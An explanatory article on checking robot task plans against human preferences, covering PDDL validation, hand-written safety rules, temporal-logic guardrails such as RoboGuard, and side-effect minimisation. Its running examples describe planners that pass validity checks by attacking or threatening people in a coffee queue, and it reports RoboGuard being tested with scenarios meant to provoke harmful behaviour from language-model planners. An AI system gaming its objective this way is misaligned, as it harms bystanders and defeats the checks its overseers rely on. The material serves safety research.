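# Checking a robot's plan against human preferences

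## What a plan check covers and what it leaves out

Task planning is the branch of robotics and artificial intelligence in which a program chooses a sequence of actions, called a plan, before a robot carries out any of them. A plan might be to drive to the shelf, lift the crate, drive to the loading bay and lower the crate. Classical planners find plans by searching a logical model of the robot's surroundings, which engineers have usually built by hand. In newer systems, a language model writes the plan from an instruction in ordinary English and a description of the scene. Engineers can check either kind of plan before the robot moves. The usual check is a logical test of whether the robot can perform each action when its turn comes and whether the last action leaves things as the user requested.

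A plan can pass this check and still be dangerous, or one that the people around the robot would never accept. For example, a plan to fetch coffee by attacking the people in the queue with a knife passes. This is because of what the check tests, which is easier to explain after naming the parts of a planning problem.

### Fluents, actions and goals

The check relies on a model that describes the world as facts and actions. A fluent is a fact that actions can change, such as "the knife is on the table". A state is the set of fluents that are true at one moment. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) explains that classical planning treats a state like a database, so any fluent missing from the set counts as false. An action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can perform it, and effects, which are the fluents it makes true or false. All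 other fluents stay the same. The goal is a set of conditions that must be true when the plan ends.

Most researchers write planning tasks in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from 1998. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) describes it as a community standard. A PDDL task consists of a domain, which lists the fluents and actions, and a problem, which lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal.

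The definition of a valid plan follows from these parts. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, write it with a function M, which takes a state and an action and gives the next state. M has a value only where the action's preconditions hold. A plan a₁, …, aₙ is valid (they use the word "feasible") when

s₀ is the starting state, sᵢ = M(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ) for every i from 1 to n, and the goal holds in sₙ.

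A plan check requires only that each action is possible in the state the previous action leaves behind and that the final state satisfies the goal. The value of a fluent that appears in neither the goal nor any precondition never affects the result. Klassen and colleagues say in the slides they presented with their paper that the goal fluents have to become true, while the others "can take any value".

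### How a plan validator works

A plan validator is a program that applies this definition. The standard one is VAL, which its developers first built for the third International Planning Competition in 2002, where it checked several thousand plans from competing planners. Howey and Long (2003), in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1*, explain that agreement on what the language meant came first. Once the competitors shared a definition of a valid plan, a program could apply it to all their plans. Much of VAL's narrowness comes from this origin, because a competition assumes the problem is correct and checks only the plan.

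VAL takes the domain, the problem and a plan, and simulates the plan from the starting facts. Before each action, it tests the preconditions against the current state. If they hold, VAL deletes the fluents the action makes false, adds those it makes true and updates any numerical values. After the last action, it tests whether the final state satisfies the goal. Howey and colleagues distinguish between an executable plan, whose actions can all be carried out, and a valid plan, which is executable and also reaches the goal.

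VAL can also check conditions that must hold over a period of time. For an action with a duration, a modeller can add an invariant, a condition that must stay true from start to end. In planning work for the Mars lander Beagle 2, the developers used an invariant to require that the battery's charge never drop below a critical level while solar power charged it and other activities drained it. Checking only the start and end would have missed a dip in between, so VAL computed the charge as a function of time. PDDL later added conditions on the course of a whole plan. Planning.Wiki lists Gerevini and Long's 2005 paper on plan constraints in the version called PDDL3. A plan check can therefore cover more than the end state, but only if someone writes the condition.

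When a plan fails, VAL can suggest how to repair it. Howey and colleagues give the example of a factory machine whose start action has a long and complicated precondition. If the action fails only because the machine is not switched on, VAL's advice is to make that one fact true. A person or another program must then find an action that does this. All of this feedback concerns plans that fail. If a plan works, VAL passes it without commenting on how it works.

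### The coffee queue

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has for years used a coffee errand to show what goes wrong when a machine has a single fixed objective. In an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), he pointed out that someone who asks a person for a cup of coffee does not mean that nothing else matters, or that the person should kill everybody else in the Starbucks if that is what it takes to get the coffee before closing time. In a set of his lecture slides, the robot uses a Taser on the other customers instead. Klassen and colleagues adapted the example to classical planning, with a robot that kills everyone in the line, and this version is easy to write in PDDL.

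Suppose that two customers stand ahead of the robot and that a knife lies on the counter. The goal is one fluent: the robot has coffee. To order, the robot must have nobody ahead of it, and to pick up the coffee it must have ordered. Each customer takes three waits to serve. Classical planning leaves out events that the robot does not cause, so the modeller has to write the queue's progress as an effect of the robot's own waiting. The model also contains this action:

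```
(:action attack
  :parameters (?c - customer)
  :precondition (and (holding-knife) (ahead ?c))
  :effect (and (injured ?c) (not (ahead ?c))))
```

The patient plan consists of six waits, an order and a pick-up, 8 actions in all. The other plan has 5, and a validator goes through it like this:

| Step | Action | Precondition tested | Change to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | take the knife | the knife is on the counter | the robot holds the knife |
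| 2 | attack customer 1 | the robot holds the knife; customer 1 is ahead | customer 1 is injured and no longer ahead |
| 3 | attack customer 2 | the robot holds the knife; customer 2 is ahead | customer 2 is injured and no longer ahead |
| 4 | order | nobody is ahead of the robot | the robot has a coffee on order |
| 5 | pick up the coffee | the robot has a coffee on order | the robot has coffee |

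Both plans are valid because each action's preconditions hold when it is executed and the goal is true at the end. A planner that looks for the shortest plan returns the second. The action counts are illustrative and would change with details such as the barista's speed, but the planner would still choose between the plans by length alone, regardless of which is more decent.

The plan would fail in a real café, since the staff would be unlikely to then serve the robot. The validator cannot take this into account. According to a textbook that Klassen and colleagues quote, classical planning excludes actions by anyone other than the planning agent, so the model includes neither the barista's refusal nor the police.

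### The knife and the child

The second example comes from Zhang and colleagues, who use it to introduce DESPITE, their benchmark for dangerous plans. A person tells a household robot to put down the knife it is holding and mentions that a child is nearby. One plan has two actions: move to the table and place the knife on it. Another has four: move to the table, open the drawer, place the knife inside and close the drawer. Both plans are valid because the robot puts down the knife, but the shorter one leaves it within the child's reach.

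The instruction itself is harmless, so a filter that screened requests for harmful content would let it through. The person even supplied the relevant fact. Zhang and colleagues argue that a safety test has to examine the actions the planner chooses.

The two examples differ in where the harm occurs. In the queue, a fluent for injury becomes true halfway through the plan, so the simulation contains the harm even though the check ignores it. In the kitchen, nobody gets hurt in any state of the 2-action plan, so even a perfectly accurate simulation would not show an injury. To be hurt, the child would have to walk over and pick up the knife, which is an action by someone other than the robot, after the plan's last state. A check on this model can test at most for exposure, meaning a knife on a table with a child close to it. Zhang and colleagues do this in their model, where placing the knife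 on the table counts as a danger whenever the fluent "a child is near the table" is true.

### Three causes of the gap

Valid plans turn out badly for different reasons, and the remedy depends on which reason applies.

A model may include a harm that nothing forbids. In the coffee queue as written above, the model has a fluent for injury and the simulation tracks it correctly, but neither the goal nor any precondition refers to it. Adding one line to the goal, that no customer is injured, fixes this. The 5-action plan then fails the check, and the shortest valid plan is the one with the waiting. The kitchen example is similar, since the model contains both the position of the knife and the nearness of the child, and a modeller could forbid the combination. Each repair is easy, but the list of harms to forbid is open-ended. In the World Economic Forum interview, Russell described a machine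 that fixes the acidity of the oceans with a reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Its owner adds a condition about oxygen, but the reaction then poisons the fish, so the owner has to add a condition for the fish and then consider the seaweed.

Sometimes the model omits the harm altogether. If the injury fluent is deleted from the attack action, the action's only effect is to remove a customer from the queue. The plan and the real café are unchanged, but no one can write a condition about injury because the model has no symbol for it. Klassen and colleagues suspect that classical planning paid so little attention to side effects, the changes a plan makes that are not part of its goal, because people design planning models by hand for particular tasks and often leave out the symbols needed to represent those effects. They expect this to change as models become more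 general, perhaps because programs learn them from data. Learned models may describe far more of what an action does, but they may also be inaccurate or incomplete, which can itself cause unwanted effects. A plan validator's verdict is correct relative to the model, and a more careful simulation cannot recover a fact that the modeller left out.

A third kind of objection concerns how the robot reaches the goal or who bears the result. Suppose the robot can threaten a customer, who then leaves the queue unharmed. It could then get its coffee in 6 actions, by taking the knife, threatening each of the two customers, putting the knife back, ordering the coffee and picking it up. If the model does not record why a customer left, this plan ends in the same state as waiting patiently. In both cases the robot has its coffee, the queue is empty and the knife is on the counter, so no condition on the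 final state can distinguish the two plans. A modeller can get around this by adding a fluent that becomes true at the first threat and stays true. Zhang and colleagues do something similar with a counter that goes up whenever an action triggers a danger, so that the final state reflects what happened along the way. This works, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a threat, and some customers might feel threatened by a loud "excuse me" from a large robot.

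Who is affected by the result matters just as much. Klassen and colleagues mention a plan that ends with the robot holding a screwdriver, which suits the robot's next job but obstructs anyone else who needs it. Similarly, a cook who is halfway through chopping onions, with the child safely in a high chair, may be annoyed to find the knife shut in a drawer. The fluents are the same as before, but the right answer is different because the person affected is different. VAL's developers acknowledged this limit in 2004, when they wrote that some goals are hard to express in any planning language because they are political, ambiguous or changeable, among other things. Their answer was to leave such goals to human planners and use the validator to confirm that the resulting plan was executable.

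### Valid, safe and wanted plans

A valid plan meets the definition given above. A safe plan is a valid plan that triggers none of the dangers defined by a particular test, so a plan can be safe by one test and unsafe by another. A wanted plan is a valid plan that the people it affects would accept if they understood what it does. In his lecture slides, Russell draws a related distinction between machines whose actions achieve "their objectives" and machines whose actions achieve "our objectives". Validity concerns only the machine's objectives, because the goal in the PDDL file is the machine's objective however well or badly it captures what anyone intended.

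Recent work still uses "unsafe" for plans that simply would not work. *SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that pauses a language model while it is still reasoning, extracts the plan so far and passes it to a verifier, which is VAL in the main experiments. The verifier labels the plan VALID if it is safe and reaches the goal, SAFE-BUT-NOT-GOAL if it is safe but does not reach the goal, and UNSAFE if it violates either an action's preconditions or an explicit safety constraint. This definition allows for real safety rules, but the main experiments use five standard planning domains, such as stacking blocks and routing parcels, where the paper states that the UNSAFE label mostly reflects failed preconditions. For example, a plan that tries to move a block while another block sits on top of it is labelled UNSAFE, even though the attempt would fail without hurting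 anyone.

The label "safe" affects how readers interpret the results. Xu and colleagues found that, averaged over the five domains, none of the three language models in their main tests revised an unsafe draft plan more than 37% of the time. This is a finding about planning errors, though out of context it sounds like one about dangerous robots. It is useful because feedback from the verifier raised the largest model's success rate from 82.8% to 93.2%. Xu and colleagues also say openly that their guarantee holds relative to the task specification and does not cover omissions in the model. But a reader who sees the word "safe" in an abstract will not expect the tests to involve blocks.

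The table below applies these labels to the two running examples, assuming nobody has supplied a safety constraint. The "safe" column refers to a simple test that counts injuries and knives left within a child's reach.

| Plan | Actions | Verifier's label | Safe | Wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order at once, with two people ahead | 2 | UNSAFE | no, since it is not valid | no |
| Wait, order, pick up | 8 | VALID | yes | yes |
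| Attack both customers, order, pick up | 5 | VALID | no | no |
| Threaten both, return the knife, order, pick up | 6 | VALID | yes | no |
| Leave the knife on the table near the child | 2 | VALID | no | rarely |
| Shut the knife in the drawer | 4 | VALID | yes | usually |

The check gives the alarming label to the robot that tries to order out of turn and the reassuring one to the robot that stabs two people. A better planner does not fix this. Fast Downward, a classical planner that Xu and colleagues used for comparison, solved all 500 of their tasks, but if set to find the shortest plan in the coffee model, it would choose one that uses the knife. Adding a safety test can also fail to prevent harm. The threat plan passes a well-intentioned test because the test covers only injuries.

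The plan needs a further test, and there are five main views of what that test should be. Designers can write rules against unwanted outcomes, or they can limit side effects in general, as Klassen and colleagues do with a planner that looks for plans that disturb other agents' goals as little as possible. Some researchers judge plans by moral principles, others compare a plan with the wishes of a particular person, and a newer group asks a language model whether the plan is acceptable. These views differ on three questions: whether a planner that recognises a danger also avoids it, whether anyone can settle the requirements before judging the plan and who that should be, and whether a danger is visible in the plan before the robot carries it out.

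## Writing unwanted outcomes down as rules

A plan validator can test a prohibition the way it tests a precondition. If the modeller adds the condition that no customer is ever injured, then in each state it simulates, the validator looks up whether a customer is injured, just as it looks up whether the robot holds the knife before an attack. The result is a yes or no that is the same on every run, and if the plan fails, the validator reports the number of the step that caused the failure. Anyone who dislikes the condition can read it and propose a different one, which is much harder to do with a trained model's judgement.

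An engineer who wants to keep a robot away from a known harm should probably start by writing that harm down as a rule. Exact checking still leaves two problems. The formal language has to be able to express the conditions people care about, and somebody has to translate a rule in ordinary words into a formula about a particular room.

### Two kinds of rule

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, built rules of this kind into a classical planner. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The paper opens with two examples of machines that follow their orders exactly. A construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steam roller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A software agent brings disk use below 90%, as ordered, by deleting irreplaceable documents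 that had no backup.

Weld and Etzioni considered more general remedies. A designer could give the planner a utility function, which scores every state of the world, but the planner would then have to look for the best plan instead of any acceptable one, and in the worst case examine every plan. A designer could also use a general logic of time and require a proof that each action is harmless, but they judged this computationally intractable. They settled for two narrow kinds of rule that a planner can test with little computation.

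A dont-disturb rule protects a condition at every step. In the notation used earlier for valid plans, where s₀ is the starting state and sⱼ is the state after action j, a plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) when

for every j from 1 to n, if C is true in s₀ then C is true in sⱼ.

A restore rule applies only to the final state, and it gives way to the goal. A plan satisfies restore(C) when

if C is true in s₀, then C is true in sₙ or the goal requires C to be false.

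If C contains a variable, the test applies to each object separately. The rule for the software agent is

dont-disturb(written-to-tape(f) ∨ file(f)),

where ∨ means "or". Every f must either have a copy on tape or still exist as a file.

Both definitions refer to the starting state, so the agent is responsible only for changes it makes. If a rule forbids making any of a set of files readable and one of them already is, the agent need not fix it. A technical advantage is that dont-disturb rules can never contradict each other, because a plan with no actions satisfies them all, whereas no program can decide in every case whether a set of ordinary constraints is consistent. The disadvantage is that the rules don't cover a danger already present at the start, so a robot that finds the knife lying next to the child can leave it there.

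Dont-disturb always takes priority over the goal, and the goal always takes priority over restore. If the agent can free disk space only by deleting valuable files, it should refuse the order. If it can carry out an order only by leaving one file uncompressed, it should still carry out the order.

In the pothole example, the designer needs both kinds of rule. A dont-disturb rule that keeps the highway clear would stop the robot from parking the steam roller there, so the repair could not begin. A restore rule lets the robot park there but requires it to clear the road afterwards. But the planner drops any clean-up task that it cannot achieve, so a robot with no means of removing oil would still finish the repair and leave any spilled oil on the road. The designer would have to notice this and write a separate dont-disturb rule against spilling oil.

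### Four ways to repair a plan

Weld and Etzioni do more than reject finished plans. Before their planner adds an action, it compares each effect of that action with each dont-disturb rule and works out the circumstances in which the effect would break the rule. Suppose that the software agent is about to add the command that deletes paper.tex. The effect is that paper.tex is no longer a file. The rule allows this if there is a copy on tape, so the comparison returns the condition "paper.tex is not on tape". The planner then has four options:

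- **Disavow.** If the effect was already true at the start, the action does no new damage and the planner can add it. This fails here because paper.tex exists at the start.
- **Confront.** Some effects occur only under a condition, and the planner can make sure that the condition is false when the action runs. Deletion is unconditional, so this fails too. It would work for a command that empties the wastebasket, since the planner could move paper.tex out of the wastebasket beforehand.
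- **Evade.** The planner can make the returned condition false, so that the rule still holds after the action. Here it would copy paper.tex to tape and then delete it.
- **Refuse.** The planner leaves the action out and looks for another way to free space.

The agent therefore archives the document or leaves it alone. Either would satisfy the owner, although the planner has no information about why the document matters.

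The test takes little computation. If an action has e effects and a rule contains c basic conditions, the comparison takes time proportional to e × c. The attack action in the coffee model has two effects, so testing it against a rule about injury alone takes two comparisons. The repairs also take little computation to set up. Refusing takes constant time, for instance, and disavowing takes time proportional to the size of the starting state. Their effect on the search for a plan is harder to predict. Refusing actions leaves fewer branches to explore, which can speed up the search, but it can also force the planner to look much deeper for a safe solution, or to search forever.

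For restore rules, the planner first finds a safe plan for the goal and then adds clean-up tasks, such as compressing a file again after printing it. It also tests the clean-up actions, because wiping a counter may drop crumbs on a clean floor. This method can miss a tidy plan because the planner does not go back to replace a messy action from the first phase with a clean one, even if nothing can remove the mess. Weld and Etzioni report that this never happened in the cases they investigated, and suggest that most actions in kitchens and on computers are easy to reverse.

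They admitted several limits. They assumed that the planner knows the whole starting state, that only the agent changes anything, and that every action has predictable effects. Like a plan validator, the test misses any harm that the modeller left out. Some goals legitimately use things up, as making an omelette uses up eggs, and a rule to use as little as possible could force the planner to compare every plan. The second half of Asimov's law, about harm through inaction, was the hardest part for them. They considered extending the rules to what other people do, but an agent that does not know a person's goals might tidy up while that person is still working. The agent might also neglect its tasks to look for dangers it could prevent, and they expected users to find this extremely annoying.

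### Constraints and preferences

Gerevini and Long's PDDL3 lets modellers mark some conditions on the course of a plan as preferences, which a plan may break at a price. In the coffee model, a constraint and a preference could look like this:

```
(:constraints (and
  (forall (?c - customer) (always (not (injured ?c))))
  (preference knife-stays (always (on knife counter)))))
(:metric minimize (+ (total-time)
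                     (* 5 (is-violated knife-stays))))
```

The constraint excludes plans in which a customer is injured in any state. The preference is for the knife to stay on the counter throughout, and a plan that moves it gets a 5-point penalty. For plans without durations, total-time is the number of actions, so the planner looks for the plan with the lowest total of actions plus penalty points.

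The weights allow trade-offs, which Weld and Etzioni had left as an open problem, but these trade-offs can favour a harmful plan. With two customers ahead, the plan that threatens them scores 11 with the penalty, so the patient plan wins with a lower score of 8. With four customers ahead, the patient plan takes 14 actions and loses to the threatening plan, which takes 8 and scores 13 with the penalty. The time saved by the threat grows with the queue, so a long enough queue will outweigh any fixed penalty, even if a modeller raises it. Serious harms belong among the constraints, with preferences kept for matters where a trade-off is acceptable.

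Other languages treat preferences in more detail. In *Planning with Preferences using Logic Programming*, Son and Pontelli describe a trip with three legs and ten means of transport for each leg, which gives 1,000 possible plans. One of them is to walk the whole way, which most people would reject unless the trip was short. They treat the goal as a hard constraint and preferences as soft ones. Someone who prefers to take a taxi to the airport can still drive if there is no taxi, but if the taxi were part of the goal, that person would have no plan. They use answer set planning, a kind of logic programming in which a modeller can add a preference without rebuilding the planner. Son, Pontelli and colleagues (2022) explain in *Answer Set Planning* that the modeller writes the preference as extra rules alongside those that encode the problem.

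Their language can refer to actions as well as states, and the choice matters. They give two formulas for someone who dislikes taxis:

always(¬occ(call_taxi(home)))

always(¬available_taxi(home))

The symbol ¬ means "not" and occ means that an action occurs. The formula about calling is satisfied if the traveller never calls a taxi from home, while the formula about availability is satisfied only if no taxi is ever available there, whoever called it. In the café, a rule against the attack action would not cover an injury that the robot caused by knocking someone over. A rule against the injury would cover injuries from both causes, provided that the model records them. The threat does not change the state in this way, so the simplest rule against it names the action.

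Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith (2011), in *Specifying and computing preferred plans*, extend this language so that users can say how much they prefer one option to another. Their example is Claire, who is tired and wants to be at home with her hunger satisfied. One formula says that she never drives while it is snowing:

always(¬(∃x ∃y occ(drive(x, y)) ∧ isSnowing))

Here ∃ means "there is some" and ∧ means "and", so the formula rules out driving between any two places in the snow. A plan either satisfies such a formula or breaks it. For meals, Claire can instead rate each option by how far it is from ideal: 0 for spaghetti, 0.4 for pizza and 0.5 for crêpes. She strongly prefers spaghetti and is nearly indifferent between the others. Users can also state conditional preferences, such as Claire's preference for staying in and cooking if she already has the ingredients for something she knows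 how to make. Bienvenu and colleagues' planner updates these formulas after each action, so it can evaluate a partial plan.

Safety rules often need much less than this. An avoid condition is a formula that makes no reference to time and must be false throughout the plan. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) presents it as a simpler case of the constraints in PDDL3 and shows that a planner can exploit this simplicity. The obvious method is to discard each state where the condition is true. The paper's planner also detects states from which the condition is unavoidable, both by learning during the search and by using simplified versions of the problem. In a large experiment, these techniques often did better than only discarding bad states or translating the condition into an ordinary planning problem.

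An avoid condition is stricter than a dont-disturb rule when the danger is present from the start. If the knife begins on the table next to the child, an avoid condition against that combination rejects every plan, including one in which the robot takes the knife away. A dont-disturb rule allows the robot to take the knife away, but it also allows the robot to do nothing.

### Rules about order in time

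The word "always" in these formulas comes from linear temporal logic, or LTL, a formal language for describing sequences. An LTL formula combines statements about single steps with operators that refer to time. G φ means that φ holds at every step from now on, F φ means that it holds now or at some later step, and X φ means that it holds at the next step. The formula φ U ψ means that ψ holds sooner or later and φ holds at every step until then. A ban on entering a region is the simplest kind of rule:

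G(!goto(region_1))

The exclamation mark is another way of writing "not", so the formula says that the robot never goes to region 1.

LTL is more useful when the order of events decides whether a plan is acceptable. A robot may need to pass an emergency exit, but it should not stay there. An avoid condition on going to the exit would ban both. An LTL rule can separate them:

G(goto(exit) → F(!goto(exit)))

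Whenever the robot goes to the exit, it must later do something else. To check this rule, a program converts it into a small machine that reads the plan one action at a time. The machine needs two states, say "clear" and "blocking". It starts in "clear", switches to "blocking" when it reads goto(exit), and switches back when it reads any other action. The plan passes if the machine finishes in "clear". Going to the exit and then to the office passes, but the reverse order fails.

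### RoboGuard

A formula about region 1 only works in a building that has a region 1, so engineers cannot write such scene-specific formulas in advance for a robot that explores new places. Most people who use a robot could not write them at all. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoboGuard, which uses a language model to write the formulas. RoboGuard checks plans from a language-model planner against general rules in English. In the main experiments, the rules were to respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid hazardous areas.

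RoboGuard has two parts. The first receives a list of the robot's possible actions, the rules, and a map of regions, objects and the routes between them. A language model that never sees the user's instructions applies each rule to the map, reasoning step by step, and writes formulas and the reasons for them. If the map contains a construction site, for example, the rule about hazards might become a formula that bans the robot from going there. RoboGuard then joins all the formulas into one.

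The second part, which contains no language model, converts the combined formula into a state machine like the one above and runs the proposed plan through it. If the machine ends in an accepting state, the plan is returned unchanged. Ravichandran and colleagues describe this part as producing a plan that follows the original as closely as the safety rules allow, but the algorithm they print is simpler. If the plan fails, it returns the safety formula in place of the plan, so the robot has restrictions but no edited list of actions. Weld and Etzioni's planner instead changes the plan itself, for instance by adding a backup before a deletion.

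The formulas change as the robot learns about its surroundings. In one trial the map was empty at first, so RoboGuard wrote no restrictions and the robot could explore freely. When a person appeared on the map, RoboGuard added a formula that kept the robot from driving into them. Designers can also change the rules to suit the job. For a robot that looks for disaster victims, Ravichandran and colleagues dropped the privacy rule and added one against obstructing first responders.

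In simulated tests meant to provoke harmful behaviour, RoboGuard cut the execution of unsafe plans from over 92% to below 3% while still letting the robot carry out all the safe tasks. Ravichandran and colleagues also prove that its output satisfies the safety formula whatever plan it receives. They point out that the robot is therefore only as safe as the formula. The remaining failures occurred when the language model left out a formula or wrote one badly. Some tests required it to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. When the researchers removed the model's step-by-step reasoning, it left out some restrictions and got others wrong.

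### When the formula does not match the words

The main objection to this approach is that exact checking doesn't correct a bad translation. If the formula differs from what the rule's author meant, the check enforces the wrong rule just as reliably. For example, the formula about the emergency exit follows a pattern that RoboGuard's instructions recommend to the language model for rules against blocking a place, but it refers to the robot's actions, not its position. A plan that goes to the exit and then inspects the exit door passes because inspecting and going count as different actions, even though the robot is still standing in the doorway.

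One way to handle translation errors is to measure how often they occur and ask for help when one is likely. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that translates English instructions into LTL and lets the user choose a target success rate. It builds the formula one symbol at a time, asking a language model the same question several times for each symbol and using each answer's share as a measure of confidence. In one example, two of five answers are "pick up the red box", one is "pick up the red package", one is "pick up the green bottle" and one breaks the format. The system discards the invalid answer and merges the box with the package because the words are close in meaning. The red box then has a share of 0.75 and the green bottle 0.25.

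Language models are often confident and wrong, so these shares are not reliable probabilities. The system calibrates them with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses known cases to decide how many candidate answers to keep. For each instruction whose correct formula they already have, the researchers record the lowest share that a correct symbol received at any step. They use these figures to set a cut-off, which is lower when the user asks for a higher success rate. For a new instruction, the system keeps every answer above the cut-off. If one answer remains, it goes into the formula. If several remain, a second language model answers the same question, and the system keeps only the answers that both models support. If there is still more than one, the user chooses. The user can also stop the translation if none of the answers is right, which counts as a failure.

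Sundarsingh and colleagues prove that this procedure meets the target on average if new instructions come from the same distribution as the calibration examples and the user chooses correctly when asked. They tested it on 1,000 delivery and transport instructions. With targets of 95%, 97% and 99%, the measured success rates were 94.44%, 96.77% and 99.24%. At the 99% target, the user had to help with 4% of the formulas, compared with 36.5% without a second model.

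This is a good answer to careless translation, but it is less reassuring for a robot with many rules. If each of 20 formulas has a 99% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is about 82%. The instructions in the dataset are also much easier to translate than most safety rules. "Never pick up crate 8" names the action and the object, which leaves little doubt about the formula, whereas "Respect privacy" names neither, and there may be no agreed formula to check a translation against. RoboGuard's language model has to determine what privacy requires in a particular office, which is closer to interpretation than to translation.

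Even simple instructions can have two meanings. One example instruction from Sundarsingh and colleagues is to avoid region 5 until reaching street 4 "while" delivering a pass from a house to an office. In one reading, avoiding region 5 and delivering the pass are separate requirements, so the robot may begin the delivery before it reaches street 4. In the other, the delivery comes after street 4. The two readings produce formulas that are not equivalent. The researchers counted only their intended reading as correct, and they acknowledge that the guarantee may fail if the robot's users interpret such sentences differently from the people who calibrated it. Both this system and RoboGuard used GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. A better model would probably make fewer mistakes, but it could not determine from the sentence alone which meaning the speaker intended.

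*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robot manipulation, distinguishes formal guarantees, statistical support and purely empirical results. By this division, checking a plan against a formula offers a formal guarantee, ConformalNL2LTL offers statistical support for translating instructions, and the evidence that RoboGuard writes the right formulas is empirical. A claim about the whole system can be no stronger than the evidence for the formulas. The survey also counts an omitted constraint as a safety failure in its own right.

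### Rules for the queue and the kitchen

The 1994 rules can handle both running examples. For the coffee queue, the obvious rule is dont-disturb(¬injured(c)), where c stands for any customer. Nobody is injured at the start, and the attack injures its victim unconditionally, so the planner's only option is to leave the attack out of the plan.

If the model also contains the threat, a planner that looks for the shortest plan will now choose that over waiting. The modeller could ban threats by name and then wait for the next trick. A better rule has the same form as the one about files on tape:

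dont-disturb(ahead(c) ∨ served(c))

Each customer who is ahead of the robot at the start must stay ahead until served. Attacking or threatening a customer breaks this rule, because the customer leaves the queue without being served. Waiting satisfies it. The original model has no fluent for having been served, so the modeller must add one and make it an effect of waiting. The rule would be too strict if the robot could politely ask to go first, because it would forbid this even when the customer was happy to agree.

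For the kitchen, the rule must link the knife to the child:

dont-disturb(¬on(knife, table) ∨ ¬near(child, table))

At the start the robot is holding the knife, so the condition is true. Placing the knife on the table while the child is nearby would make it false. If the model lets the robot move people, the planner might have it carry the child away from the table and then put the knife down as planned. Otherwise, the planner has to find another place for the knife, and the shortest plan is to move to the table, open the drawer and place the knife inside. These three actions leave the drawer open, so the rule restore(closed(drawer)) adds a fourth, closing it.

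| Rule | Plan it rules out | What the rule-writer had to know |
|---|---|---|
| Injure no customer | attacking the queue | that an errand for coffee can involve violence, and that the model records injury |
| Customers stay ahead until served | threatening the queue | that a robot can clear a queue without hurting anyone |
| No knife on the table when the child is near it | leaving the knife on the table | that children reach for knives, and that this child can reach the table |
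| Leave the drawer closed | leaving the knife in an open drawer | that an open drawer is no safer than the table |

The rule-writer had to know the hazards, the fluents that represent them and the shortcuts that a planner would find around each rule. The list is short because both accidents were described in advance, and a real kitchen may have more hazards than anyone could list. A general rule such as "harm nobody" would spare the rule-writer some of this work. But the language model that turned it into formulas would then have to connect the knife, the table and the child, and RoboGuard's language model sometimes missed such connections.

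## Limiting changes that nobody asked for

Someone who sends a robot for coffee doesn't mention the other customers, the furniture or the knife on the counter, and almost certainly wants them all left as they are. A plan check can apply this default to everything in the model, so nobody has to list the hazards in advance. It compares the world before and after the plan, ignores the changes the person asked for and penalises the rest.

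Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, give the best reason to trust this default. A robot usually starts work in a place that people have already arranged to suit themselves, so an unrequested change is more likely to do damage than good. The test can also catch accidents that no rule-writer foresaw. For example, if the model records whether a vase is broken, a plan that breaks it gets a penalty even without a rule about vases. Weld and Etzioni's restore rules work similarly, but only for conditions that a designer has picked out.

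### Counting changed fluents

Klassen and colleagues define the simplest version of the test in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*. A fluent f is a side effect of a plan when

f has different values in s₀ and sₙ, and f is not part of the goal.

They call a valid plan fluent-preserving if no other valid plan has fewer of these side effects.

The table below gives the count for the running examples. In the coffee model, we assume that picking up the coffee completes the order and that the fluents tracking the waiting return to their starting values after each customer. In the kitchen, the robot starts a few steps from the table, and the goal is that it no longer holds the knife.

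| Plan | Changes outside the goal | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, order, pick up | two customers no longer ahead | 2 |
| Threaten both, return the knife, order, pick up | two customers no longer ahead | 2 |
| Attack both, return the knife, order, pick up | two customers no longer ahead; both injured | 4 |
| Attack both, order, pick up | two customers no longer ahead; both injured; knife off the counter; knife in the robot's hand | 6 |
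| Leave the knife on the table near the child | robot gone from its old position; robot at the table; knife on the table | 3 |
| Shut the knife in the drawer | robot gone from its old position; robot at the table; knife in the drawer | 3 |

Waiting gets a penalty of 2 and the original attack gets 6, so waiting is the better plan, and nobody had to write a rule about injury. However, the threat ties with waiting. The robot is also, oddly, penalized for customers who were simply served, because in this model its waiting moves the queue.

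Adding detail to the model makes this worse. The earlier rule against clearing the queue needed a fluent for whether a customer has been served. With that fluent in the model, waiting changes two more facts, for a total of 4, while the threat still changes only 2 and so ranks first. Even attacking both customers and putting the knife back now ties with waiting.

The modeller could give injury a much larger weight than the other fluents, as Klassen and colleagues suggest for a broken vase. But deciding which fluents need large weights takes much of the same knowledge about hazards as writing rules does.

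In the kitchen, the table and drawer plans tie at 3 because each moves the robot once and the knife once. Leaving the drawer open would be a fourth change, so the count favours closing it. But if the robot can also put the knife on the floor where it is standing, that plan has only one side effect and ranks above the other two.

### Counting what other agents lose

Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that the simple count doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. They mainly propose measuring what a plan stops other agents from doing afterwards. Earlier work on learning agents often protected only the agent's own future options. Klassen and colleagues show why this is too narrow with the example of a tall robot that puts something on a high shelf, where the robot can still reach it but shorter agents can't.

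One example is a robot truck that has to reach a factory and leaks oil into every square of the map it touches. Animals cannot enter an oily square. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck takes the direct route, it blocks all three goals. The truck can clean as many as three squares, and a plan that uses this ability well leaves the tree and the fountain within reach.

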